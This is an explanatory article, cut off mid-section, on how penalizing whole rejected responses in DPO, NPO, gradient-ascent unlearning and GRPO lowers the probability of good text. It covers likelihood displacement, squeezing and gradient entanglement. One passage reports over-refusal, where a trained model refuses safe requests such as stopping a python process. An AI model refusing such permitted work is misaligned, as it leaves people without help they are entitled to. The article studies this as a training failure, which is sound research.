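# Penalizing whole rejected responses in safety training: the damage to good content and how to limit it

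## What it means to train against a bad response

A language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on examples of how to respond to people. This later stage includes safety training, where the model learns to refuse dangerous requests and keep private material out of its answers.

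Much of the later training uses bad examples as well as good ones. The trainer takes a response that the model should not give and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make that response less probable. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) call this a negative gradient in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. The common methods use a whole-response penalty, meaning they apply the negative gradient to every token because the response as a whole was bad. But an answer that leaks somebody's address consists mostly of ordinary grammar. If training makes that grammar less probable along with the address, it can harm good answers, which need the same grammar.

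### From tokens to the probability of a response

To choose the next token, the model first turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding. From the hidden embedding it computes one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, its probability is

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u}e^{z_u}}$$

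The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so whatever one token loses, others must gain.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The left-hand side is the log probability of the response.

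The consequence is visible in a harmless example from a test of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or text from a model. For *TOFU* (2024), Maini, Feng and colleagues had GPT-4 write twenty questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, with some details, including birthplace, fixed in advance. They trained models on all 200 authors and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The text to remove is called the forget set, and the text on which behavior should stay the same is called the retain set. One item, which *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) reproduces, is about the birthplace of an invented author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti.

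In a shortened version, a user asks where a private author was born, and the model answers "The author was born in Kuwait City". Only the place name is unwanted. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each word counts as one token.

| Token | Probability | Log probability | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The | 0.90 | −0.105 | benign |
| author | 0.80 | −0.223 | benign |
| was | 0.95 | −0.051 | benign |
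| born | 0.90 | −0.105 | benign |
| in | 0.98 | −0.020 | benign |
| Kuwait | 0.60 | −0.511 | unwanted |
| City | 0.90 | −0.105 | unwanted |

The log probability of the answer is the sum of the third column, about −1.12. A penalty on the answer pushes down on all seven terms in that sum, without singling out "Kuwait". Halving the probability of "was" lowers the total by 0.69, the same as halving the probability of "Kuwait". But the five benign tokens, those that would be harmless or correct in a good response, could begin a true answer about any author in the retain set.

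Unlearning researchers have several names for this division. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) separates "unwanted words" from "general words" and gives a birthplace as an example of unwanted content. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) calls the tokens "forget-specific" and "structural", and warns that unlearning the structural ones can damage general language ability. In a sample output from *Multilingual Amnesia*, one unlearned model answered that "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Paris, France", which is an intact sentence with the wrong birthplace. Another model also gave Paris but garbled the name into "al-Kait", although the question contained it.

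### Four ways to lower the probability of bad text

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps to reduce a quantity called the loss. Most of the work discussed here uses one of four losses.

**Gradient ascent** is the simplest. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) took the ordinary training objective, which makes a text more probable, and reversed its sign. Written as a loss to minimize over the forget set $D_F$, it is

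$$L_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average. In plain words, training keeps making the forget set less probable, and the formula contains no point at which to stop.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** learns from pairs. For each prompt the trainer has a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the better and the worse of two answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the loss

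$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\big],\qquad g(y)=\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so $g(y)$ is how much a response's log probability has increased since training began. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can drift from the reference. The loss falls as $g(y)$ for the preferred response rises relative to $g(y)$ for the rejected one.

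An update on this loss raises the log probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The same weight scales both changes, and it is larger when the model ranks $y_l$ above $y_w$. Suppose the preferred answer to the birthplace question is "I do not know where the author was born". The words "the author was born" occur in both responses, so a single update raises their probability in one context and lowers it in the other.

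**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** is DPO without the preferred response. A request to forget something supplies text to remove but nothing to put in its place, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, deleted the $y_w$ term and obtained

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

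The loss shrinks as the unwanted response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model, and the push weakens as that happens.

**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)** belongs to reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for each. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematics. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at one question, and a checker gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$, for instance 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an attempt states how far its reward lies above or below the average of the group:

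$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then maximizes

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of a token divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds this ratio near one, within a margin $\varepsilon$. Attempts that beat the group average become more probable and attempts that fall short become less probable. The original version also subtracts a term for drifting away from the reference model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves that term out, as the formula above does.

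Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token has an advantage of about +1.73 in a right attempt and about −0.58 in a wrong one. If six of the eight are right, each token in the two failures gets about −1.73. A failure therefore gets a heavier penalty when the model usually solves the question, and such a failure may well contain a good deal of correct reasoning.

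None of the four formulas includes a token mask, which would exempt chosen tokens from the penalty, or token weights, which would scale the penalty on each token. Gradient ascent treats every token of the bad text the same. DPO and NPO scale the penalty differently for each response, but apply the same factor to every token within it. Clipping in GRPO is a partial exception, because a token in a failed attempt gets no further push once its probability has dropped past the margin. But clipping depends only on how far the token's probability has moved, not on whether the token was wrong. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that clipping hardly matters when the model trains on fresh attempts, since the ratio of new to old token probabilities then stays close to one.

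### Why trainers use bad examples at all

There are two reasons to train against bad responses rather than use good examples alone, even if the penalty also falls on good text. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves, as Rafailov and colleagues note. There is also evidence that models miss something when they learn only from good examples.

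Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B on multiple-choice science questions. Training on 6,615 correct answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. Correct answers became more likely, but plausible wrong answers barely became less likely. They then trained a second copy on wrong answers and scored each option by the first copy's log probability minus the second's, which raised accuracy to 81%. Near-misses, meaning wrong options from the same question, helped more than irrelevant text. The experiment is good evidence that wrong answers carry information, but weaker evidence for penalties, because no model was trained with a negative gradient. The second copy learned to make wrong answers more probable, and only the subtraction lowered their scores.

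In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested the penalty alone by training two models on only their own wrong answers to mathematics problems, with a reward of −1 on every token. One of them, Qwen3-4B, then solved 94.0% of the problems in the MATH test set on a single attempt, compared with 93.9% after GRPO, which learns from both right and wrong answers. Training only on right answers did not improve that model. So a whole-response penalty can work well, at least when a checker can verify the answer and the model already has most of the skill.

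Deng and colleagues found a smaller benefit in the same direction. When they removed the negative gradients from GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average performance on mathematics tests fell by 1.3%. They still concluded that penalizing all of a partly correct answer is suboptimal. For preference training, Tajwar and colleagues report that methods that use a negative gradient, or that train on the model's own fresh responses, generally beat methods that only imitate a fixed set of good responses. The case for keeping negative examples is therefore fairly strong, and the practical problem is to keep their benefit without penalizing the good content in rejected responses.

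### Three kinds of damage

The most direct harm from training is likelihood displacement, in which preferred responses become less probable while the training loss improves. This can happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log probabilities. Suppose both responses start with a log probability of −10, and training takes the preferred one to −12 and the rejected one to −20. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, although the preferred response is now about seven times less probable.

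The harm depends on where the lost probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls the displacement benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, such as a paraphrase, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. It may go to whatever response was already most likely, a tendency known as the squeezing effect. In one of the paper's experiments, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests from 74.4% to 33.4%.

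Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which the model refuses a safe request, often because it resembles an unsafe one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program, and *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) uses a question about killing someone in the video game Call of Duty. *XSTest* (2023), an early test for the problem, traced it to oversensitivity to particular words and phrases. This diagnosis does not establish which part of training caused the oversensitivity. A model might learn to refuse requests containing "kill" because training penalized answers containing the word, or because it saw many such requests refused.

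Capability loss is the broadest of the three because the model gets worse at tasks unrelated to the bad text. In unlearning, Maini and colleagues measure the remaining capability with a score called model utility, the harmonic mean of nine results on retained authors, real authors and general facts. A collapse in any one of the nine pulls the whole score toward zero. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent quickly drove model utility to zero and turned the output to gibberish, which they named catastrophic collapse.

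The damage is not always that severe, and model size seems to matter. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* used gradient ascent to remove 32 text samples at a time from models of several sizes. The average score on four dialogue tasks fell from 9.4 to 2.6 in the smallest model (125 million parameters), but only from 11.5 to 11.1 in the largest (2.7 billion).

The damage is also uneven across the other things a model knows. Maini and colleagues made a Llama-2 model forget 5% of the invented authors by combining gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. Its answers about the remaining invented authors became much worse, while its answers about real authors worsened less and its answers about general facts barely changed.

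## How a penalty on one response lowers the probability of others

Penalizing one response also changes the probability of responses that never appear in the training data. This happens partly because the probabilities of all tokens in a prediction must add up to one, so lowering one changes others. It also happens because the model uses the same parameters for every prediction, so an update meant for one text also changes what the model writes in similar contexts.

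### One penalized token

The softmax formula makes the log probability of a token $y$ equal to its logit minus the logarithm of the denominator:

$$\log p_y = z_y-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives $1-p_y$ for the token itself and $-p_j$ for every other token $j$. Penalizing $y$ means stepping the opposite way. With a step of size $\eta$, the logits become

$$z_y \leftarrow z_y-\eta\,(1-p_y),\qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j+\eta\,p_j\quad (j\neq y)$$

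The penalty lowers the logit of $y$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Raising the other logits makes $y$ less probable because it enlarges the softmax denominator, and the most probable token contributes most to that denominator.

The table uses a vocabulary of four tokens with invented probabilities and a step size of 1. It shows the result of penalizing the least likely token, D, and of penalizing the most likely one, A. The last column shows a paired update, discussed below, that rewards B and penalizes D.

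| Token | Start | Penalize D | Penalize A | Prefer B to D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.003 |

When the trainer penalizes D, D's probability falls by less than one percentage point, but A's rises by ten. Nearly all of A's gain comes from B and C, which the trainer did not penalize. Their logits rise by 0.20 and 0.09, but they still lose probability because A's logit rises by 0.70 and softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

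Penalizing A instead has the opposite side effect, and all three other tokens gain. A little algebra gives the dividing line. For a small step, a token $i$ other than $y$ gains probability only if

$$p_i>\sum_v p_v^2-p_y$$

If D is penalized, the right-hand side is about 0.53 and only A exceeds it, so only A gains. If A is penalized, the right-hand side is negative, so every other token gains. This happens whenever the trainer penalizes the model's most likely token, because the sum of squares can never exceed the largest probability. Penalizing a likely mistake therefore spreads probability over the alternatives, while penalizing something the model would hardly ever write can shift probability from the alternatives to the most likely token.

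The factor $1-p_y$ also matters for benign tokens. In the birthplace example, "was" had a probability of 0.95 and "Kuwait" 0.60, so a step of size 1 lowers their logits by 0.05 and 0.40. At first, the penalty therefore has little effect on most words that the model predicts with confidence, including much of the grammar. But under gradient ascent, the push on "was" grows as the word becomes less probable, and at a probability of 0.50 it is ten times as strong as at the start. This may partly explain why light unlearning can leave sentences intact while long runs end in gibberish.

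### The squeezing effect in language models

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) used the term "squeezing effect" for the shift of probability to the most likely token other than the penalized one. They proved that, if the hidden embedding stays fixed, this token always gains probability and the penalized token always loses it. In their setting, the step size $\eta$ is the learning rate times the squared length of the hidden embedding, so a small learning rate does not guarantee a small step.

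In a simulation of a single prediction with 50 possible outputs, a penalty on one output spread its probability evenly over the others when the probabilities started out nearly equal. When a few outputs dominated and the penalty fell on one with a probability of about 0.00001, the top output became more likely and all the others became less likely, including three that had been fairly likely. The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 outputs, and a real language model usually has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens.

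In their test on language models, Ren and Sutherland trained six models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs at a time. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log probability of the two responses, rephrasings of each, answers to unrelated questions, and random sentences. During DPO, almost all of these became less probable, eventually including the preferred responses.

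To find out where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the token with the highest probability under the model at every position in each preferred response. The log probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data). Ordinary training on the preferred responses had raised the log probability of those responses by less, from −130 to −90. The top tokens need not form a sensible answer when put together. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the growing dominance of these tokens explains why models sometimes repeat themselves after preference training. In one of their sample outputs, advice about calf exercises breaks down into a long string of questions beginning "What if it makes you".

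Two further observations fit the theory. Longer supervised training before DPO, which concentrates the model's predictions, led to a faster decline once DPO began. The decline slowed when Ren and Sutherland trained a model on both the preferred and rejected responses before DPO, so that the later penalty fell on text that was already likely under the model. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the modified model's answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude did so in 60%. This comes close to a causal test, although the modified model had also trained on twice as many texts. The method is awkward for safety training because the model first learns to write the responses it should avoid. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) warns against using it where those responses contain sensitive material.

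The same reasoning helps explain why the source of the rejected responses matters. Responses in a fixed dataset often come from people or other models, and the model in training may give them very low probability, like token D. Responses it has just generated are more like token A.

DPO's updates shrink once the model clearly separates the chosen response from the rejected one, which provides a partial safeguard. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images as well as text, finds that this safeguard is often too weak because of "easy negatives", rejected responses that still produce large updates even though the loss on them is already small.

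A model can still get worse at other tasks when training keeps the preferred responses likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) examines a version of DPO with an added term for this purpose. A response's reward is a scaled measure of how far its log probability has moved since training began. The reward stayed within 0.1 of zero for preferred responses and fell to −14.2 for rejected ones, yet the model got worse at some tasks outside the training data. The paper describes the rewards as consistent with squeezing, but they show only that the rejected responses lost probability, not which text gained it.

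Squeezing and likelihood displacement are more useful as separate terms, because preferred responses can also lose probability for reasons other than squeezing. Some papers treat them as the same thing, including *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, which traces the problem to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where penalties make prediction errors grow fastest.

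### Which parts of a response escape the penalty

In DPO each penalty comes with a reward for the preferred response, and part of the penalty cancels. Suppose the preferred answer is "The author was born in a place I cannot disclose" and the rejected one is "The author was born in Kuwait City". The loss depends on the difference between their log probabilities, which are both sums over tokens. The first five terms are the same in both sums, because the model predicts the same words from the same preceding text. Subtraction removes them:

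$$\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)=\sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\sum_{t\ge k}\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})$$

Here $k$ is the first position where the responses differ. The reference model's terms also cancel, so an identical opening contributes nothing to the update.

At position $k$ the model must choose between "a" and "Kuwait" after the same text, so the reward and the penalty act on the same set of logits. For every other token $j$, the penalty raises the logit by $\eta p_j$ and the reward lowers it by the same amount. The net effect is that the preferred token's logit rises by $\eta$ and the rejected token's falls by $\eta$. The last column of the table above shows no squeezing. B's probability doubles, and the probabilities of A and C fall only because B's has risen.

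After position $k$, the preceding text differs between the two responses, so the cancellation is no longer exact. The penalty on "City" has no counterpart in the preferred response. In DPO, the damage to good text therefore comes mainly from benign tokens after the responses diverge, and the number of these tokens depends on the pair. If the preferred answer is "I do not know where the author was born", the responses differ from the first word, so every benign token in the rejected answer is penalized.

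Ren tested whether squeezing still happens when each penalty is paired with a reward, using a toy model with 16 tokens that predicts each token only from the one before it. Training on random preferred sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter, but adding equally strong penalties on random rejected sequences made them more concentrated. The experiment shows that squeezing can build up in paired training, but it is weak evidence of how much to expect, because random sequences are very different from real responses.

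Other losses cancel less:

- **Gradient ascent and NPO** have no preferred response, so nothing cancels. The penalty reaches "The author was born in" as well as "Kuwait City". Trainers often add ordinary training on the retain set, which can push the same words back up, but it does so after other prompts and offsets the penalty only as far as the model treats those prompts alike.
- **Length-normalized preference losses**, such as SimPO, divide each response's log probability by its length. A shared opening then cancels only if the responses are equally long. If the preferred response has 40 tokens and the rejected one 10, each opening token gets a reward weighted 1/40 and a penalty weighted 1/10, a net penalty.
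- **GRPO** compares a whole group of attempts. If all of them start with the same words, the total weight on each of those words is proportional to $\sum_i A_i/|y_i|$, the sum of the advantages, each divided by the length of its attempt. The advantages add up to zero, so the opening cancels if the attempts have equal lengths or if the trainer weights all tokens equally.

When attempts differ in length, GRPO can penalize even an opening that every attempt shares. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts were right, with advantages of about +1.73 for the right ones and −0.58 for the wrong ones. If the right attempts have 200 tokens and the wrong ones 100, dividing each advantage by its attempt's length and adding the results gives 2 × 1.73/200 − 6 × 0.58/100, or about −0.017. Training therefore makes the shared opening less probable, although it has no bearing on which attempts succeed.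 Training on failures alone, as Zhu and colleagues did, leaves no positive advantages to offset the penalty.

### Gradient entanglement

Beyond the shared opening, the reward and the penalty still act on the same parameters. The gradient of a log probability lists how fast it rises as each parameter increases. Let $\nabla_w$ and $\nabla_l$ be the gradients for the preferred and the rejected response. A small DPO step moves the parameters by $C(\nabla_w-\nabla_l)$, where $C$ is a positive number. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derived what this does to each response:

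$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\big(\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2-\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle\big)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\big(\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle-\lVert\nabla_l\rVert^2\big)$$

The squared norm $\lVert\nabla\rVert^2$ measures the size of a gradient. The inner product $\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle$ measures how far the two gradients point the same way. Because each response's change depends on the other's gradient, Yuan and colleagues call the effect gradient entanglement. The preferred response rises and the rejected one falls only if

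$$\langle\nabla_w,\nabla_l\rangle\le\min\big(\lVert\nabla_w\rVert^2,\lVert\nabla_l\rVert^2\big)$$

Suppose the squared gradient norms are 4 for the preferred response and 9 for the rejected one. With an inner product of 2, the preferred log probability rises by $2C$ and the rejected one falls by $7C$. With an inner product of 5, both fall, the preferred one by $C$ and the rejected one by $4C$. The gap still widens, so the loss decreases.

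If the preferred response has the larger gradient instead, the probabilities of both responses can rise. That is also a safety problem, because an unsafe response becomes more likely while training appears to succeed. Yuan and colleagues trained models on TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of online posts. In one comparison, both log probabilities rose in Mistral 7B and fell in Llama-3 8B. They report that the rejected response often has the larger gradient, which makes both probabilities more likely to fall.

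Such drops in probability can be common within a single dataset. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) tracked 92,900 preferred summaries from TL;DR while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. After one epoch, a significant portion of the summaries had become much less probable.

Penalizing a rejected response lowers the probability of the preferred one largely through the words they share after they diverge. Yuan and colleagues analyzed a single DPO step in a simplified model, using two responses that differ by one word in the middle. In the preferred response, the words before the difference kept their probability, the differing word became more likely, and the words after it became less likely. The total drop was larger when the shared ending was longer.

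The update rule for a single token shows how a penalty on one response can lower the probability of another. Suppose the preferred response is "Positive sentiment", the rejected response is "Negative sentiment", and the model gives "sentiment" a probability of 0.95 after "Positive" and 0.85 after "Negative". The reward raises the word's logit by $1-0.95=0.05$, and the penalty lowers it by $1-0.85=0.15$. If the model treated the two positions as the same, the logit would fall by 0.10 in both. The analysis assumes that the model gives the shared words a higher probability in the preferred response, which will not be true of every pair.

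Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of short messages. When the answers were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred answer became more likely. When both answers ended in "sentiment", the preferred answer became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement". The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the words the two answers shared were almost the same. The order of the three results matches the theory, but the condition predicted that the preferred answers would become more likely even with the added words, so the one-step approximation does not fully explain the results.

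Training on one pair can also change the probability of responses outside it. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one DPO step on one pair raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one, and hardly affected unrelated text. But it also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one. The paper calls this semantic spillover and suggests that it could cause likelihood displacement when a dataset contains many related pairs.

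### Reducing the weight of shared words

If shared words cause much of the trouble, giving them less weight should help. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*. They call a token ambiguous if the other response contains the same token or one with a similar meaning.

The AAO method compares the model's vector for each token with the vectors for tokens in the other response, and gives the token a similarity score $S$ between 0 and 1. A small added network learns two cutoffs. Tokens above the upper cutoff get a weight of $(1-S)^2$, which approaches zero for close matches. Tokens below the lower cutoff get $1+S$, and those in between keep a weight of 1. The method also adds two terms to the loss, one of which directly raises the probability of preferred responses.

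On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, AAO won 41.0% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, compared with 26.0% for DPO. On a set of harmful requests, a safety classifier classified 91.3% of responses as harmless with AAO and 83.1% with DPO. AAO also beat DPO on every reported measure in the three other models Li and colleagues tested, though the gain in harmlessness was small where DPO already scored above 95%. Random token weights did not help the base model, which won 25.4% of comparisons on Arena-Hard and gave 83.4% harmless responses, so it matters which tokens lose weight. The added reward for preferred responses accounts for some of the improvement, since results worsened when Li and colleagues removed it.

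Li and colleagues also conclude, on weak evidence, that ambiguous tokens inside pairs contribute to the squeezing effect. Their plots of token probabilities after training show that DPO lowers the probability of the top token and raises that of others, which is the reverse of what Ren and Sutherland mean by squeezing. The benchmark results do support the broader claim that shared words interfere with preference training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a more rigorous analysis, tracking the gradients of these tokens during training, is still missing.

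### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

A preferred response can become less likely even when each response is a single token, so shared words cannot be the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues used prompts that present a statement and ask whether the model agrees. They first trained three models to give the preferred one-word answer, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. In every case, the preferred token's probability dropped at some point during training, with average drops ranging from 0.21 to 0.96.

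| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The size of the fall does not reliably indicate the harm. The largest fall, in the last row, was benign because the probability went to other spellings of "yes", whereas in the smallest, in Gemma-2B, some of the probability went to the opposite answer. Results were similar without the initial training and with a different preference loss.

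These falls are puzzling at first because both tokens follow the same prompt, and in the four-token example a paired update on a shared prompt could only raise the preferred token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that this always holds if the hidden embedding stays fixed, though in real training it changes too. From this result, they argue that squeezing cannot fully explain likelihood displacement. Ren and Sutherland agree that the reward cancels the squeezing when the preceding text is identical, but expect squeezing to dominate when it differs.

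The model stores an unembedding vector $W_v$ for each token $v$. A token's logit is the inner product of this vector and the hidden embedding. DPO raises the preferred token's logit relative to the rejected token's by moving the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$, where $y^+$ is the preferred token and $y^-$ the rejected one. This also raises the logit of any other token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

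A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can favor "Yes". The first coordinate represents negation, and "No" is at (2, 1) while "Never" is at (3, 0). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1), which points away from negation because "Never" has the larger first coordinate.

| Token | Unembedding | Change in logit per unit of movement | Probability before | Probability after half a unit |
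| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

"No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained far more than either.

Razin and colleagues' theorem for single tokens states this in general form. The log probability of the preferred token falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this quantity is:

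$$\langle W_{y^+},W_{y^-}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y^+,y^-}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

The first term is large when the two tokens have similar unembeddings, as words with similar meanings often do. The sum is large when the unembeddings of other likely tokens point in the direction of the update. A companion theorem states that the tokens whose unembeddings align best with $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$ gain the most. Training also changes the unembeddings, which pushes the preferred token's probability up, so that probability falls only when the quantity above outweighs this push.

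The theorem is compatible with the GPT-2 experiment, in which the preferred single word gained probability. The preferred word can gain or lose probability, depending on the model and the words. The theorem shows that a one-word contrast is not automatically safe.

For longer responses, the similarity of their hidden embeddings also matters, and Razin and colleagues use it to compute a score for screening pairs. They see the same pattern in the experiment where refusal training made Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse less often. For over 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected response were refusals, so the pairs were like "No" and "Never", only longer.

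## Checking a training run for damage

Likelihood displacement and damage to other skills can occur even while the training loss falls. The easiest checks use numbers that training software can record during the run, and the most demanding one requires a second training run.

### Log the preferred and rejected responses separately

A trainer who watches only the gap between the two log probabilities cannot tell whether either one is rising or falling. The table tracks one preference pair, using invented numbers and $\beta=0.1$.

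| Step | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −40 | −42 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 100 | −38 | −50 | 12 | 0.31 |
| 200 | −45 | −75 | 30 | 0.06 |
| 300 | −60 | −110 | 50 | 0.01 |

The gap and the loss improve throughout, but the preferred response becomes less probable after step 100. By step 300 it is almost 500 million times less probable than at the start. If the response has 50 tokens, this is a more modest fall of 0.4 in log probability per token, which cuts each token's probability by about a third on average. Dividing by length makes long and short responses comparable.

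Sasaki and Sato (2026) published a real log with this pattern in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 preference pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones fell from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap grew from 11.7 to 128.6. The run was far longer than normal, but the preferred responses lost probability even though the model trained on them 1,000 times.

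Standard software already records the data needed for this check. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library's DPO trainer logs a reward for the preferred responses. This reward is their average change in log probability relative to the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$. In the invented table it would go from 0 to 0.2, then to −0.5 and −2.0. A negative value means the preferred responses have become less probable than under the reference model.

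A positive reward can also hide a decline. *ACPO* (2026) reports a test on models that process images and text, in which the preferred reward under DPO rose briefly and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward reached −25. The paper calls this likelihood displacement. It would not count under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the start of training with the end, because the preferred responses were still more probable than at the start.

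Averages also hide changes in individual responses. In the experiments for *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences*, 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. If that holds for other datasets, logging the probability of each preferred response after one epoch would identify most of the lasting declines.

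The log does not show which other skills have suffered, even when the preferred responses stay likely, as they did in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*. That experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about company filings. The model's accuracy at sorting requests into five categories fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, while its accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed. Neither task appeared in the preference pairs.

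The same experiment shows why a trainer should measure accuracy as well as log probability. The log probability of correct answers fell by 1.47 per token on the sorting task and 1.04 on a task that required structured commands, but accuracy fell by 30 points on sorting and only 3.5 on structured commands. The scoring method also affects the measured accuracy. Partway through training, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under a strict text comparison, because it marked "1" wrong where the answer key had "Item 1". A scorer that accepted both gave 98.8%.

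Trainers also should not simply try to make preferred responses as likely as possible. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that neither a higher likelihood of better responses nor a larger gap in likelihood between better and worse responses consistently improved a model's win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Find out where the probability went

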